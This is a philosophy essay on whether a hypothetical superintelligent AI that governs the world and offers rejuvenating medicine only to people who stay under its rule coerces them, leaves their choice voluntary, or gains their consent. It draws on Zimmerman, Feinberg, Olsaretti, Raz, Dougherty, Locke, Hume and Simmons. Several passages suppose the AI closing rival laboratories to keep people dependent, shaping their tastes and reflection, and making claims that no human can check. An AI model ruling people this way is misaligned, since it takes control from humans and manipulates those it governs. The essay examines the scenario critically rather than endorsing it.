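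Zimmerman's main example is set on an island with two factories, both with terrible jobs. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him work so that he won't starve. In the other version, the second owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and offers the same terms. The man has the same reason to accept either job. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper took away the better jobs he could have had on the mainland.

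The conditions apply similarly to medicine. Zimmerman imagines someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected man an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to call this coercion, but he would call the same price exploitation if all the other penicillin had been lost through no fault of the seller.

On this account, an AI would not coerce Ana by merely declining to share its medicine, but it would if it shut down every other laboratory capable of making the medicine and then demanded obedience in exchange for treatment. This applies only if those laboratories could really have supplied the medicine, because closing human laboratories would not take it away from her if only a superintelligence could ever make it.

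An AI that governed the world would probably have reasons to shut down rivals other than keeping patients, because another superintelligence could be extremely dangerous. Zimmerman's cases of two prosecutors bear on whether those reasons matter. One has a strong case for heroin trafficking, brings the charge, and only afterwards thinks of offering a lesser charge in return for information. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into the same deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor coerces the defendant, though he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention.

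An AI that banned rival superintelligences purely for safety would resemble the prosecutor with the strong case. But safety would not explain closing laboratories that could make the medicine without building anything dangerous. If the AI closed those too, Ana would have good reason to suspect that it wanted to keep her dependent.

The AI could also stop rivals without banning them. Zimmerman describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steel plant that its owners were closing. A study had found the business viable, but nobody would lend them the money. He leaves open whether investors who refuse to lend are preventing an alternative or merely failing to help with it. Leavers who wanted to develop their own medicine might likewise need chips and electricity that the AI controlled. If the AI refused to supply these, Zimmerman's theory would not settle whether it was coercing anyone.

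### Coercing and exploiting

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), counted more offers as coercive than Zimmerman does. In his best-known case, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she sleeps with him. He didn't make the child ill or the woman poor. Feinberg still thinks the offer coerces her, because her only alternative to accepting it is unacceptable. He also thinks the offer increases her freedom, since before it she had no way to save her child.

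An AI could easily put someone in this woman's position. A mother might object to the AI's rule but have a child with a cancer that only the AI can cure. If the AI will treat the child only on condition that she stays, Feinberg would say that it coerces her, even if it has never hindered another laboratory. Ana's case is less clear, because she could live tolerably outside. On Feinberg's view, the same proposal made to everyone could coerce the mother but not Ana.

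Those who side with Zimmerman would say that the millionaire exploits the woman without coercing her. Garnett, who thinks that offers can coerce, also distinguishes coercion from exploitation. A buyer who pays a starving man $1,000 for a kidney both coerces and exploits him. If the buyer pays a million dollars, the man still has no real choice but to sell, so the buyer coerces him just as much, but it is much harder to say that the buyer takes unfair advantage of him.

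The charge of exploitation is weak against the AI because a superintelligence that needs nothing from people gains little from Ana's obedience, whereas the factory owner gets cheap labour and the millionaire gets sex. If the AI merely declines to share its technology, it may be neither coercing her, on Zimmerman's view, nor exploiting her in the ordinary sense. She could still object that it was withholding something precious to her that it could give at almost no loss to itself.

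Frankfurt's theory makes that objection more precise. He thinks that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat if she depends on the proposer for it, needs it to keep her welfare from getting much worse, and is asked for something unfair in return. Ana clearly depends on the AI. She probably does not need the forgone 175 years in Frankfurt's sense, because without them her life would be about as long as it was always going to be. The mother of the sick child clearly needs the treatment.

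Whether the AI's terms are fair depends on how it rules. Frankfurt imagines a judge who tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a $50 fine. The judge has the thief in his power but asks for less than he fairly could, so he is making an offer as well as a threat. If the AI asked people who stay only to keep a few simple rules against harming one another, as Yudkowsky hoped, it too might be asking for less than it fairly could in return for its medicine. Its terms would be much harder to defend if it also decided whom they could marry.

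### Whether a moral baseline assumes the answer

Zimmerman's deepest objection to moral baselines is that they make the argument about coercion pointless. Socialists and defenders of free markets have long argued over whether employers coerce workers, and both sides thought the answer would help show whether capitalism is just. But if employers coerce workers only when they violate the workers' rights, people must decide whether capitalism is just before they can say whether it is coercive. Zimmerman asks who would still care about coercion by then.

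The same could happen with the AI. Someone might argue that it wrongs Ana by threatening her, and that it threatens her because it withholds medicine it owes her. Calling the proposal a threat adds nothing to this argument, because if the AI owes her the medicine, withholding it already wrongs her.

Zimmerman also thinks that moral baselines give the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. Once a robber pulls a gun, his victim most wants to hand over his wallet, and does so. The victim is unfree because he never wanted to face that choice, and one can explain this without mentioning rights. Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons in which nobody's rights are at stake. A donor who has supported a college for years, and owes it nothing, threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He is surely putting coercive pressure on the college, even though he does no wrong. Kiener gives the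 similar case of a police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot.

Those who use a moral baseline have a good reply. In the kickback case, the moral premise is that the man has a right to the medicine, and the conclusion is that he may have his $50 back. These are different claims, and the idea of coercion connects them. Likewise, from the premise that the AI owes Ana its medicine, one might conclude that her promise to obey it does not bind her. That argument isn't circular as long as the premise rests on something other than the claim that the AI coerces her. But the argument still depends on that premise, so people who disagree about whether the AI owes anyone its medicine will also disagree about whether it is making threats.

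Leaving morality out creates a different problem. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the law professor Robert Hale argued that an owner's right to keep people away from his property is coercive, because the state enforces it and the owner can set terms for letting them in. A factory owner coerces workers by controlling the machines, and workers coerce him by withholding their labour. Hale wrote that transferring the factory to public officials would "neither add to nor subtract from" the constraint, but would only change who exercised it.

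On Hale's view, the AI coerces Ana simply by keeping its medicine in a locked store, but so does anyone who keeps anything from someone else. A woman who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it, since the law protects her right to refuse. If every arrangement coerces everyone, calling one coercive doesn't help show what is wrong with it. A recent critic of Hale calls this "baseline nihilism", because it leaves no way to say which comparison matters. Hale might not have minded, since he wanted to use "coercion" without moral judgment, largely to answer people who thought governments coerced and markets did not.

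Zimmerman's theory may lead to the same result. As Anderson's encyclopedia entry recounts, Lawrence Alexander (1983) pointed out that capitalists could give their capital to the workers, who would prefer that. Because capitalists refuse and guard what they own, they seem to prevent a feasible and better alternative, which would make nearly every wage offer coercive. If Ana tried to take a year's supply of injections and the AI's machines stopped her, would the AI be preventing her from having the medicine, or only declining to share it?

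Most people would want to know whose injections they were. Zimmerman discusses a pair of cases, supplied by an editor, that raise the same question about ownership. In the first, a man steals a car that its owner needs for work and offers to return it in exchange for an unpleasant favour, which is plainly coercive. In the second, the driver had stolen the car years earlier, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman isn't sure about the second case, and says that if his theory is otherwise the best, we may have to give up some intuitions. But if the theory can't distinguish preventing from not helping without considering ownership, it depends on the moral question it was meant to avoid.

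Hale's critic suggests treating coercion as a matter of fact and then asking how much each instance matters. This depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one party controls the other. A worker in a town with a single employer has a serious complaint, much stronger than that of a worker who has unemployment insurance and dozens of employers to choose from. Ana is closer to the worker in the single-employer town because the medicine is important and the AI is its only supplier, though she can refuse without starving.

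Garnett's solution is to accept two ideas of coercion. One concerns wrongs, and he agrees that it requires a moral baseline. The other concerns a way a person's life can go badly, because someone else's will controls what she does. On his account, this happens when she believes she has no bearable alternative, the other party has arranged things to get her to act, and the two do not share the same reasons. Telling whether this has happened requires no judgment about rights.

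The last of these conditions matters for a well-meaning AI. If a man gives a woman a painkiller only to relieve her pain, and she takes it for that reason, their wills agree. If he also wants to try out a new drug on her, and she doesn't care about that aim, she is subject to his will in that respect. Suppose the AI wants the mother to stay both so that her child will recover and so that she will live by its rules. She shares only the first aim, so she is subject to its will with respect to the rules. Predicting that a wiser version of her would want the rules too would not change this, because Garnett's test concerns the reasons that actually move her.

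### What would change the verdict

The AI or its makers could make a large difference in two ways. If the AI made up for the 7 years, Ana would be no worse off for refusing than if nobody had built it, and the threat in the throffer would disappear. If it let anyone who could safely make the medicine supply it to people who leave, it would no longer meet Zimmerman's condition that the proposer prevents something better. On his theory, its offer to Ana would then be genuine and uncoercive, unless one thinks it owed her the medicine all along. Feinberg would still say it coerced the mother of the sick child.

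*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) argues that philosophers since Nozick have paid too much attention to how a proposal changes someone's options and too little to the power behind it. It defends an older view, on which coercion is the use of superior power to stop people from acting, by force or the threat of force, as police, armies and gangsters do. On this view, an AI that let people go and left them alone would not be coercing them, even if it gave them nothing. It would be coercing people when it closed a rival's laboratory and when it enforced its rules on those who stayed.

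Ana could roughly judge whether the AI had made up for the 7 years by comparing life outside with what she remembers. She would find it much harder to tell why a laboratory had closed. The AI could tell her that the work there was dangerous, and that might be true, but no human could check.

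## Whether a choice is free when the alternative is far worse

A blizzard traps a climber in a mountain hut for a week. Nobody threatens her or makes her an offer, so nobody coerces her, but she does not stay in the hut by choice. Ana could be in a similar position even if the AI owed her nothing and had closed no laboratories. She might stay only because she couldn't bear life outside.

But having no good alternative doesn't always undermine a person's agreement. A patient who will die without an operation has no good alternative, yet surgeons rightly act on her consent. Her consent is valid, meaning it permits them to do something they would otherwise have no right to do. So Ana may not be staying voluntarily even if nobody coerces her, but her agreement may still be valid.

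### Rights and acceptable alternatives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that people whose options are limited, whether by nature or by others, still act voluntarily unless those others had no right to act as they did. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other or nobody. Both would have preferred someone else. Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because everyone else had a right to marry as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve, provided nobody violated anyone's rights in bringing this about.

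On Nozick's view, Ana stays voluntarily if the AI has a right to keep its medicine and the doctors have a right to stay inside. This is true even if she would die the day after leaving.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people are forced to do something, in the ordinary sense, when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if they have unreasonable ones. On his view, a worker is forced to sell his labour even if he could beg or rely on luck instead.

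Serena Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) tries to show where Nozick's reasoning fails. Hirose's *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of her later book of the same name, sets out that reasoning: an employer who acts within his rights does not infringe the worker's rights, so he does not make the worker unfree, so the worker takes the job voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects the last step because whether the worker is free depends on what other people have stopped him from doing, while whether he acts voluntarily depends on why he acts. A state that holds a justly convicted prisoner may infringe no rights, but nobody thinks he is in prison voluntarily.

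In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay complains that on Olsaretti's account a person can be forced without anyone forcing them. That is an odd use of "forced", but the climber in the hut suggests that she is describing something real.

She defines a non-voluntary choice as one that a person makes because she has no acceptable alternative. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains how the definition works:

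- **The standard is objective.** Going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable whatever anyone thinks of it. But Garnett describes someone so much in love that he can't imagine a worthwhile life without his partner, who will leave unless he breaks with his religious community. His despair does not by itself make life without her unacceptable.
- **The chooser's beliefs about her situation count.** If Ana's granddaughter wrongly believed that nobody survives a winter outside, and stayed for that reason, she would not be staying voluntarily.
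- **So does her motive.** Someone whose only alternative is starvation still works voluntarily if he would have taken the same job anyway.

False beliefs of this kind can arise without anyone lying. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, suggest that some people with long addictions have failed to quit so often that they wrongly think quitting is impossible. A trial that supplies heroin may then look like their only bearable option. The argument is hypothetical, since Henden and Bærøe have no evidence of what addicts think when they enrol. But people who had never cooked a meal or nursed a sick child without a superintelligence might well underestimate their ability to manage without one in the same way.

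### Desert City and Wired City

Olsaretti illustrates the difference between freedom and voluntariness with two cities. Daisy lives in Desert City, in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave and would like to, but she knows she would not survive the crossing, so she stays. Wendy lives in Wired City, which is surrounded by an electrified fence. She is not free to leave, but the city has everything anyone could want, and she has no wish to go. Olsaretti concludes that Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy does not.

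Ana is in Daisy's position if she dislikes the AI's rule so much that she would leave for any decent life outside, but would die within two years of leaving. Her staying is then not voluntary, even though the AI keeps its gate open. She is in Wendy's position if the AI has locked the gate but she likes living under its rule and would stay anyway. She could reasonably resent the lock, but it isn't the reason she stays. Whether the gate is open or locked is therefore not enough to show whether people stay voluntarily.

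Wendy's case is less reassuring if the city made her happy on purpose. It might be easier for a superintelligence to make people content than to make life outside bearable, and Olsaretti's definition does not take into account where people's wishes came from. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from the philosopher John Christman that considers this. Under the test, a decision is not a person's own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. Wendy passes if she would still be glad of her tastes after learning how the city had formed them. But an AI that could shape her tastes could probably shape her reflection too, so passing would mean little unless she had grown up largely outside its influence.

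People can also leave involuntarily. Ottonelli and Torresi (2024), in *Voluntariness and Migration*, ask whether migrants are forced to go if they could have met their needs at home, but only by betraying their moral principles. Some believers might think it a grave sin to obey a machine. If betraying their faith is unacceptable, they would leave because they had to, and leaving would be closer to exile. If life outside were also unacceptable, neither staying nor leaving would be voluntary.

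### An adequate range of options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people are autonomous when they partly shape the course of their own lives, and that this requires an adequate range of options. He gives two examples of people who lack such a range. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and can neither climb out nor call for help. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has a chance to think about anything else.

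The man makes plenty of choices, but none of them matters, while all but one of the woman's choices would probably get her killed. Raz concludes that people need some options with lasting consequences as well as small everyday ones, and that for most of their lives they must be able to choose without their survival being at stake.

Ana could meet this standard during her 18 years outside if she could choose her work, her friends and where to live, but not if she spent those years hiding from other people's weapons. Life under the AI would also fall short if the AI made every important decision and left people only trivial choices, such as what to have for lunch. They would then be like the Man in the Pit, however long and comfortable their lives were. Leaving might be the only important choice they ever had, and one important choice is not enough to make someone the author of her life.

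Raz's view also helps explain why some choices without acceptable alternatives are not very troubling. A woman who needs an emergency operation has no real choice about having it, but she may run her own life for decades before and after. Ana's decision, by contrast, would settle who governs her for the next 200 years.

### How good the alternative has to be

Suppose Ana could leave and live as well as a prosperous person did in 2025. Whether that alternative is acceptable depends on whether the standard is absolute or relative. An absolute standard requires only that the alternative be good enough in itself. A relative standard also requires that it not be too much worse than staying.

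Henden and Bærøe describe Olsaretti's standard as absolute, a threshold of well-being below which people suffer losses that nobody could reasonably expect them to bear. Ottonelli and Torresi also defend a floor, which they set by fundamental human needs. These include survival and material necessities, but also being with one's family, associating with others and not suffering severe humiliation. In their view, a man who could meet these needs at home but moves to a rich country for better pay does so voluntarily, even if the wage gap is unjust. They worry that people in rich countries will otherwise treat poor migrants' decisions as mere effects of circumstance, though they would never think of their own careers and marriages that way.

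Ordinary judgments about good luck also support the absolute standard. Nobody would think the clerk whose employer tripled her salary now keeps her job involuntarily. Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, cites a similar argument from the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards that it would be strange if people could validly accept a slightly attractive offer but not a very attractive one. Radcliffe Richards thinks the confusion arises because people can dislike part of a package and still want the whole. Ana dislikes the AI's rule, but she may prefer 200 years of life under it to 18 years of freedom.

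One argument for a relative standard is historical. If a government today let dissenters leave only for an island with the medicine of 1750, where smallpox was common and surgeons had no anaesthetics, few parents would think it an acceptable place to take their children, even though prosperous people in 1750 thought they lived well. If the minimum acceptable standard has risen since 1750 because medicine has improved, it is hard to see why it should stop rising in 2025. People who had lived under the AI for a century might think of Ana's 18 years as we think of surgery without anaesthetic.

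The two standards give different results as Ana's prospects outside change. Suppose the absolute floor for a 60-year-old is 15 healthy years, and the relative standard requires more than half of the 200 years she would have if she stayed.

| Healthy years if Ana leaves | Share of 200 years | Acceptable by the absolute standard? | Acceptable by the relative standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | No | No |
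| 18 | 9% | Yes | No |
| 80 | 40% | Yes | No |

The relative standard is hard to believe in the last row. Ana could leave and stay healthy until she was 140, older than anyone has ever been, yet the standard implies that she has no acceptable alternative to staying. If the AI's medicine improved until she could live another 1,400 years inside, leaving would have to give her more than 700 years to be acceptable. With a lower threshold, say a tenth, the 80 years would be acceptable at first but not after that improvement, since 80 is less than a tenth of 1,400.

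The absolute standard gives a surprising result in the first row, because the reason Ana stays also matters. Suppose again that she would give up at most 100 years to be free, so that 200 years under the AI's rule are worth 100 free years to her. She would stay if leaving gave her 2 years, but also if it gave her 18, which is above the floor. Her reason for staying is therefore not that the alternative is unacceptable, so on Olsaretti's definition she stays voluntarily, even when she would die 2 years after leaving.

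Her neighbour Ruth hates the AI's rule more. She would give up as many as 190 years to escape it, so 200 years inside are worth only 10 free years to her. Ruth would stay if leaving gave her 2 years but would leave if it gave her 18. She is in Daisy's position and Ana is not, although they face the same gate and the same dangers beyond it. This seems right. Suppose a man with no savings earns a fortune at a job he finds dull. If he would keep the job even with a decent pension, avoiding starvation is not his reason for working.

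The island with the medicine of 1750 seems unacceptable partly because the government has modern medicine and could easily put some on the boat. Suppose instead that a woman dreams of settling on a distant planet where, for physical reasons, nobody could build a modern hospital. If she stays on Earth because of the hospitals, she has made a hard choice, but few people would call it involuntary. Much of the relative standard's appeal thus seems to come from the thought that the ruler could easily give leavers more. That may be a good complaint, but it concerns what the ruler owes leavers rather than whether their choice is free.

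Raz thought that people do not choose autonomously if every option but one would probably prevent them from continuing the life they have. Before anyone built the AI, Ana expected to live about 25 more years, and she has made few plans for the next century. Someone born under the AI's rule might have begun a sixty-year course of study and be looking forward to meeting her great-great-grandchildren. Leaving would destroy that life, even if the one that replaced it was good by the standards of 2025. An absolute floor on conditions outside therefore seems right for Ana but much less so for her descendants, who might find leaving less acceptable with each generation even if those conditions stayed the same.

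### The patient who agrees to surgery

If a surgeon tells a man that he will die within a day unless she operates, he has no acceptable alternative, but his consent is plainly valid. Wilkinson calls this the "decisive counter-example" to the idea that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to undermine consent. It would be absurd to cancel the operation because the man finds the offer irresistible, when it is irresistible because it is so good for him. Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, discusses a similar case from Wertheimer, in which a patient with gangrene will probably die unless her leg is amputated, and nobody would charge her surgeon with battery if she consented.

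The AI's defenders could compare it to the surgeon. Ana is dying of old age, and the AI offers her the only cure. They might say that her consent is as good as the patient's, even if she accepts because she can't face the alternative.

Gauthier doubts such comparisons. He suggests asking what rules out the outcome each person would most like. The patient would most like to live and keep both legs, which the gangrene makes impossible. The poor mother whom Feinberg's millionaire offers to help would most like her child to be treated without having to sleep with anyone. Only the price of the surgery and the state's refusal to pay for it prevent that, and people could change both. Ana would most like the medicine without the rule, even though she would then have 150 healthy years instead of the 200 she would have by staying. The AI resembles the surgeon if the medicine can't work without the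 rule, but not if the AI could send her the medicine and has decided not to.

Consent can also be invalid because someone has wrongfully narrowed a person's options. Wilkinson compares a cancer patient with a man who agrees to donate a kidney to an assailant's sister because the assailant will otherwise kill him. Both face death if they refuse, but only the kidney donor's consent is invalid, even if the transplant surgeon knows nothing about the threat.

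In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) develops this idea with a series of cases. A man wants to get into a nightclub's VIP area. In one version, he says that unless the owner lets him in, he will stop coming to the club, which would cost it $1,000 in profit. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The club is nearly bankrupt, so the owner agrees in both versions. The owner acts just as voluntarily in each, but gives valid consent only in the first, because customers are entitled to take their money elsewhere but not to spread lies.

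Under Dougherty's proposed Complaint Principle, consent is normally invalid if a person gives it because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and she has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty affects her reasons for consenting. The gangrene patient has no such complaint against her surgeon, who did not make death the penalty for refusing. Ana has one if it is wrong for the AI to withhold its medicine from people who leave, but not if the AI is entitled to withhold it, as Uncool is entitled to stay at home.

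The principle does not settle what the AI owes Ana, but it shows that good intentions may not be enough to make her consent valid. In another of Dougherty's cases, a man knows that he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He warns her because he doesn't want her to lose them, not to manipulate her, but her consent to the pinch is still not valid. So Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings, which mattered for whether the AI coerces Ana, may not matter for whether her consent is valid. If the AI is wrong to withhold the medicine, telling her about the loss only to inform her decision does not make her consent valid.

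The same example shows that even a small penalty can make consent invalid, since someone with broken glasses is still above any plausible minimum level of well-being. So even if Ana could expect 80 healthy years outside, and therefore had an acceptable alternative, her agreement to stay might be invalid if the AI had no right to withhold its medicine from her for leaving.

### Setting the terms of a rescue

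Although the AI did not cause ageing, and its defenders could say that it is not responsible for Ana's bad alternative, it does decide what she must do to be rescued from it. Bornschein recounts an exchange about whether that is enough. The philosopher Gordon Barnes imagined a traveller lost in a desert who meets a woman who knows the way out and lets him follow her. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide does him no injustice. Olsaretti replied that it would be different if she let him follow only after he signed a contract to work for her at subsistence wages for ten years, because she would then have set her terms so that he was forced to accept them.

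Bornschein is not persuaded, because the guide did not cause the traveller to be lost, and being lost is the only reason he has no alternative. Bornschein is right that the guide did not cause the danger, but she did make the traveller choose between death and ten years of labour when she could have let him walk behind her.

One could apply this distinction to each of the AI's conditions. If rejuvenation works only for people who have weekly tests, requiring the tests is like telling the traveller to keep up. Requiring Ana to accept the AI as her ruler in every other matter is more like the ten-year contract. Her consent could be valid for the tests but not for the AI's rule.

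Consent given to other people can still be valid when the AI has acted wrongly. In another case from Dougherty, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. The bystander does not wrong her by breaking the teapot, although the bully left her with no good option. David Enoch, in *Contrastive consent and third-party coercion*, gives the example of someone who hires a bodyguard in response to a threat. He argues that people consent to one thing rather than another, so whether their consent is valid depends on which alternatives matter morally. If Ana left and hired neighbours to guard her house because the AI had wrongly withdrawn its protection, she would still owe them their wages.

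### Prisoners and research volunteers

Some offers made to prisoners are closer to Ana's situation than surgery is. In *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, Pugh (2018) considers proposals to release offenders early if they agree to medical treatment that makes them less likely to reoffend, such as chemical castration for sex offenders. The party offering release is also the one holding the prisoner.

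The legal scholar William Green objected that a man who faces a long sentence can't freely accept an offer that would spare him prison, because prison is too terrible an alternative. Pugh points out that the same reasoning would prevent seriously ill patients from consenting to treatment. Wertheimer and the bioethicist Franklin Miller defend the offer, arguing that coercion invalidates consent only when someone threatens to violate a person's rights or to neglect an obligation to that person. If the state may justly keep the offender in prison, leaving him there when he refuses violates neither his rights nor an obligation to him.

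Feinberg's view depends more on how the person became vulnerable. He thought consent to a coercive offer is nearly always invalid if the person making the offer deliberately created the vulnerability, but often valid if he merely found and exploited it. Pugh notes that this could make the prisoner's consent invalid, since the state put him in prison. He also thinks Feinberg does not make clear why the origin of the vulnerability should matter so much to consent when, on Feinberg's own theory, it does not affect whether an offer is coercive. Pugh reaches no verdict on the treatment offer, though he leans towards theories of coercion that do not rely on rights.

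By Feinberg's test, the AI did not create Ana's vulnerability to ageing, because it was already there. The AI would have deliberately created the lack of doctors in human hospitals if it had lured them away so that leavers would have nowhere to go, but not if the doctors had left because they preferred to live inside. The distinction between finding a vulnerability and creating one would be harder to draw for people born later, because their dependence on the AI would come mostly from growing up in a world it had arranged.

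The debate about paying research volunteers concerns attractive offers to people whose alternatives are ordinary. Wertheimer and Miller argued in *Payment for Research Participation* (2008) that such payments are not coercive. *Payment in challenge studies*, on research that deliberately infects volunteers with a disease, sets out Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion. A proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and only if they have no reasonable alternative to accepting. A volunteer who turns down the money goes home, so payment meets neither condition.

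*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers a patient who accepts unwelcome conditions because she is desperate and a trial offers the only therapy for her serious disease. The paper argues that she can still choose voluntarily and that the researchers' conditions may be justified, for instance because they benefit society. An AI might likewise justify requiring its patients to share their medical records, but it would need a very different argument to justify governing their lives.

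Al and colleagues worry about a different volunteer, who distrusts the researchers and has strong reasons not to take part, but can't bring herself to turn down the money. They think she may take part involuntarily even if the study is safe. They suggest limiting payments meant purely as incentives to about €100 until there is better evidence, and watching for unusually high rates of regret and withdrawal. Ana resembles this volunteer if she distrusts the AI and stays only for the extra years. But it would be perverse to apply a similar limit to her by making the AI's medicine worse until she found it easy to refuse. Asking people who stay, in confidence, whether they regret their decision would be more useful. Counting how many leave would reveal less, because people who regretted staying might still be unwilling to give up 182 years.

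Wilkinson recounts a related example from Radcliffe Richards, in which a family agrees to pay a ransom for their kidnapped child. Their consent is invalid because they are coerced, but it would be preposterous for the police to block the payment for that reason, since rules about valid consent are meant to protect the person who gives it. Similarly, if Ana's agreement to be governed is invalid, the AI should keep giving her the medicine and stop holding her to the agreement.

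## Whether staying counts as consent to be governed

If Ana agreed to be governed, her agreement may be invalid, but perhaps she never agreed to anything. Suppose the AI announced one spring that anyone who objected to its rule could leave, and ten years later she is still living in the same house. Its defenders might say that she has given tacit consent, the kind people give through what they do and not through words. Their argument has four steps:

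1. Anyone may leave.
2. Those who remain know that they may leave.
3. By remaining, they therefore express agreement to the AI's rule.
4. Their agreement makes that rule legitimate, so that the AI has a right to govern them and they have a duty to obey.

If staying counts as consent, a right to exit greatly benefits rulers as well as the people they govern, because everyone who is free to leave but stays has agreed to be governed.

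### Socrates and the traveller on the highway

The argument that staying counts as consent goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and a friend urges him to escape. He refuses, and imagines how the Laws of Athens would argue against it. Any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his property and go wherever he likes, they say, so someone who stays has implicitly agreed to obey the city or persuade it that it is wrong. They add that Socrates has had seventy years to decide, without being rushed, forced or deceived. He could have moved to Sparta or Crete, whose governments he often praised, but he hardly ever left Athens except to serve in the army.

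Socrates' staying in Athens is good evidence that he agreed to its laws, because he could have moved to another city he thought well governed. Ana, who is governed by a superintelligent AI, could take her furniture with her if she left but not the AI's medicine, and there is no second superintelligence with a constitution she likes better. She would also find it harder to persuade her ruler. An Athenian could hope to win over a jury of his neighbours, while the AI would probably have already considered every argument Ana could think of.

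John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can make them subjects. But he thought people consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week, or even travelling on its highways. A landowner's duty to obey "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so an owner who sells it may join another commonwealth or help to found one in some empty part of the world. Locke also held that parents cannot bind their children, who choose for themselves when they grow up.

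Locke made tacit consent so easy to give that it hardly means anything. On his view, a dissident who walks down a public road to a protest has consented to obey the government she is protesting against. Still, his theory fits the AI's proposal rather well, since Ana would owe obedience only for as long as she enjoyed the benefits. But she can't give all of them back. If she leaves after ten years of injections, she keeps her younger body. Either she still owes the AI obedience outside, in which case she has not really left, or she may enjoy the benefit without obeying. Locke also thought that people who consent expressly are subjects permanently, so on his view Ana would give up her right to leave if she signed an agreement to be governed.

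### Hume's artisan and Rousseau's foreigner

Hume also argued that staying can't express consent unless a person believes she has a choice. He thought that nearly everyone born under a government believes they owe it allegiance by birth, and that it would be absurd to infer a choice from the conduct of people who deny having made one. Someone born under the AI's rule might see it as something she has no choice about, like the weather. She then wouldn't regard staying as consent, even if she knew she could leave.

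Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, but Ana was there before her ruler arrived. Hume also doubted that governments were founded by consent. In the revolution of 1688, often cited as a popular choice, he counted a majority of seven hundred people deciding for nearly ten million, or about one person for every 14,000. If a company with 5,000 employees built the AI, it would be deciding for eight billion people, or one employee for every 1.6 million.

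Hume's poor artisan differs from the drowning passenger because language lessons and a year's pay would let the artisan leave. They would do little for Ana, who can already leave but stays because of what she would forgo.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that founding a state requires unanimous consent, because nobody can make a free person a subject without that person's consent. People who oppose the contract do not prevent others from making it, but they remain outside it as "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, living in its territory counts as consent. In a footnote, Rousseau limits this to free states, because elsewhere family, property, necessity, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep a person in a country against her will.

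For Ana, who was alive when the AI took charge, this means she can object without having to leave. She becomes a foreigner among citizens but goes on living in the same street. Only her descendants' residence might count as consent, and only if the AI's state is free. Staying can't show that the state is free, because we can't treat staying as consent until we know that it is.

### When silence means yes

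The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), that people can consent by keeping quiet. If a chairman tells his board that he is moving the next meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections, and hears none, the members have consented. Their silence would not count as consent if he had asked anyone who objected to cut off an arm at the elbow. The table lists Simmons's conditions for this kind of consent, slightly condensed, beside Ana's ten years of staying.

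| What silence requires to count as consent | Ana's case |
|---|---|
| The person knows that someone is asking for her consent | Met if the AI told her that staying would count as agreeing |
| There is a definite period for objecting, and she knows when it ends | Not met if she can leave at any time, because her silence never becomes final |
| Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy | Doubtful, since she must leave her home |
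| Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences | She loses 7 years or 182, depending on the baseline |

The AI could set a deadline for leaving, but then people who changed their minds later would have no way out. Asking people every ten years whether they want to stay would be better.

Whether a forgone gain counts as a harmful consequence depends on the baseline, which is an old dispute, but the answer makes little difference to what can be inferred from silence. If the chairman promised a million dollars to every member who kept quiet, he would learn no more about their opinion of Tuesday than if he had threatened to cut off the arms of those who objected.

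A defender of the AI could reply that people can consent to an arrangement without liking it. A tenant who resents her rent has still agreed to pay it. Simmons himself distinguishes consent from approval, since people consent to things they dislike and approve of things they never consented to. If Ana understands that the AI is offering medicine in return for obedience, and accepts those terms, she has made a bargain, even if she dislikes being ruled. The bargain might still be invalid if the AI had no right to set those terms.

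This is a good reply, but it works only if she saw staying as part of a bargain. The AI could find out by asking her. A superintelligence could probably ask all of its subjects in an afternoon, which no human government has time to do.

Some people would then say no and stay where they were. Michael Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), holds that an explicit refusal outweighs any consent a person's conduct seems to imply. If a diner tells the waiter she would like a veggie wrap but won't pay for it, and he brings it anyway, she owes him nothing. The waiter was free not to serve it. Likewise, if the AI doesn't owe Ana medicine, it may stop her injections when she says no.

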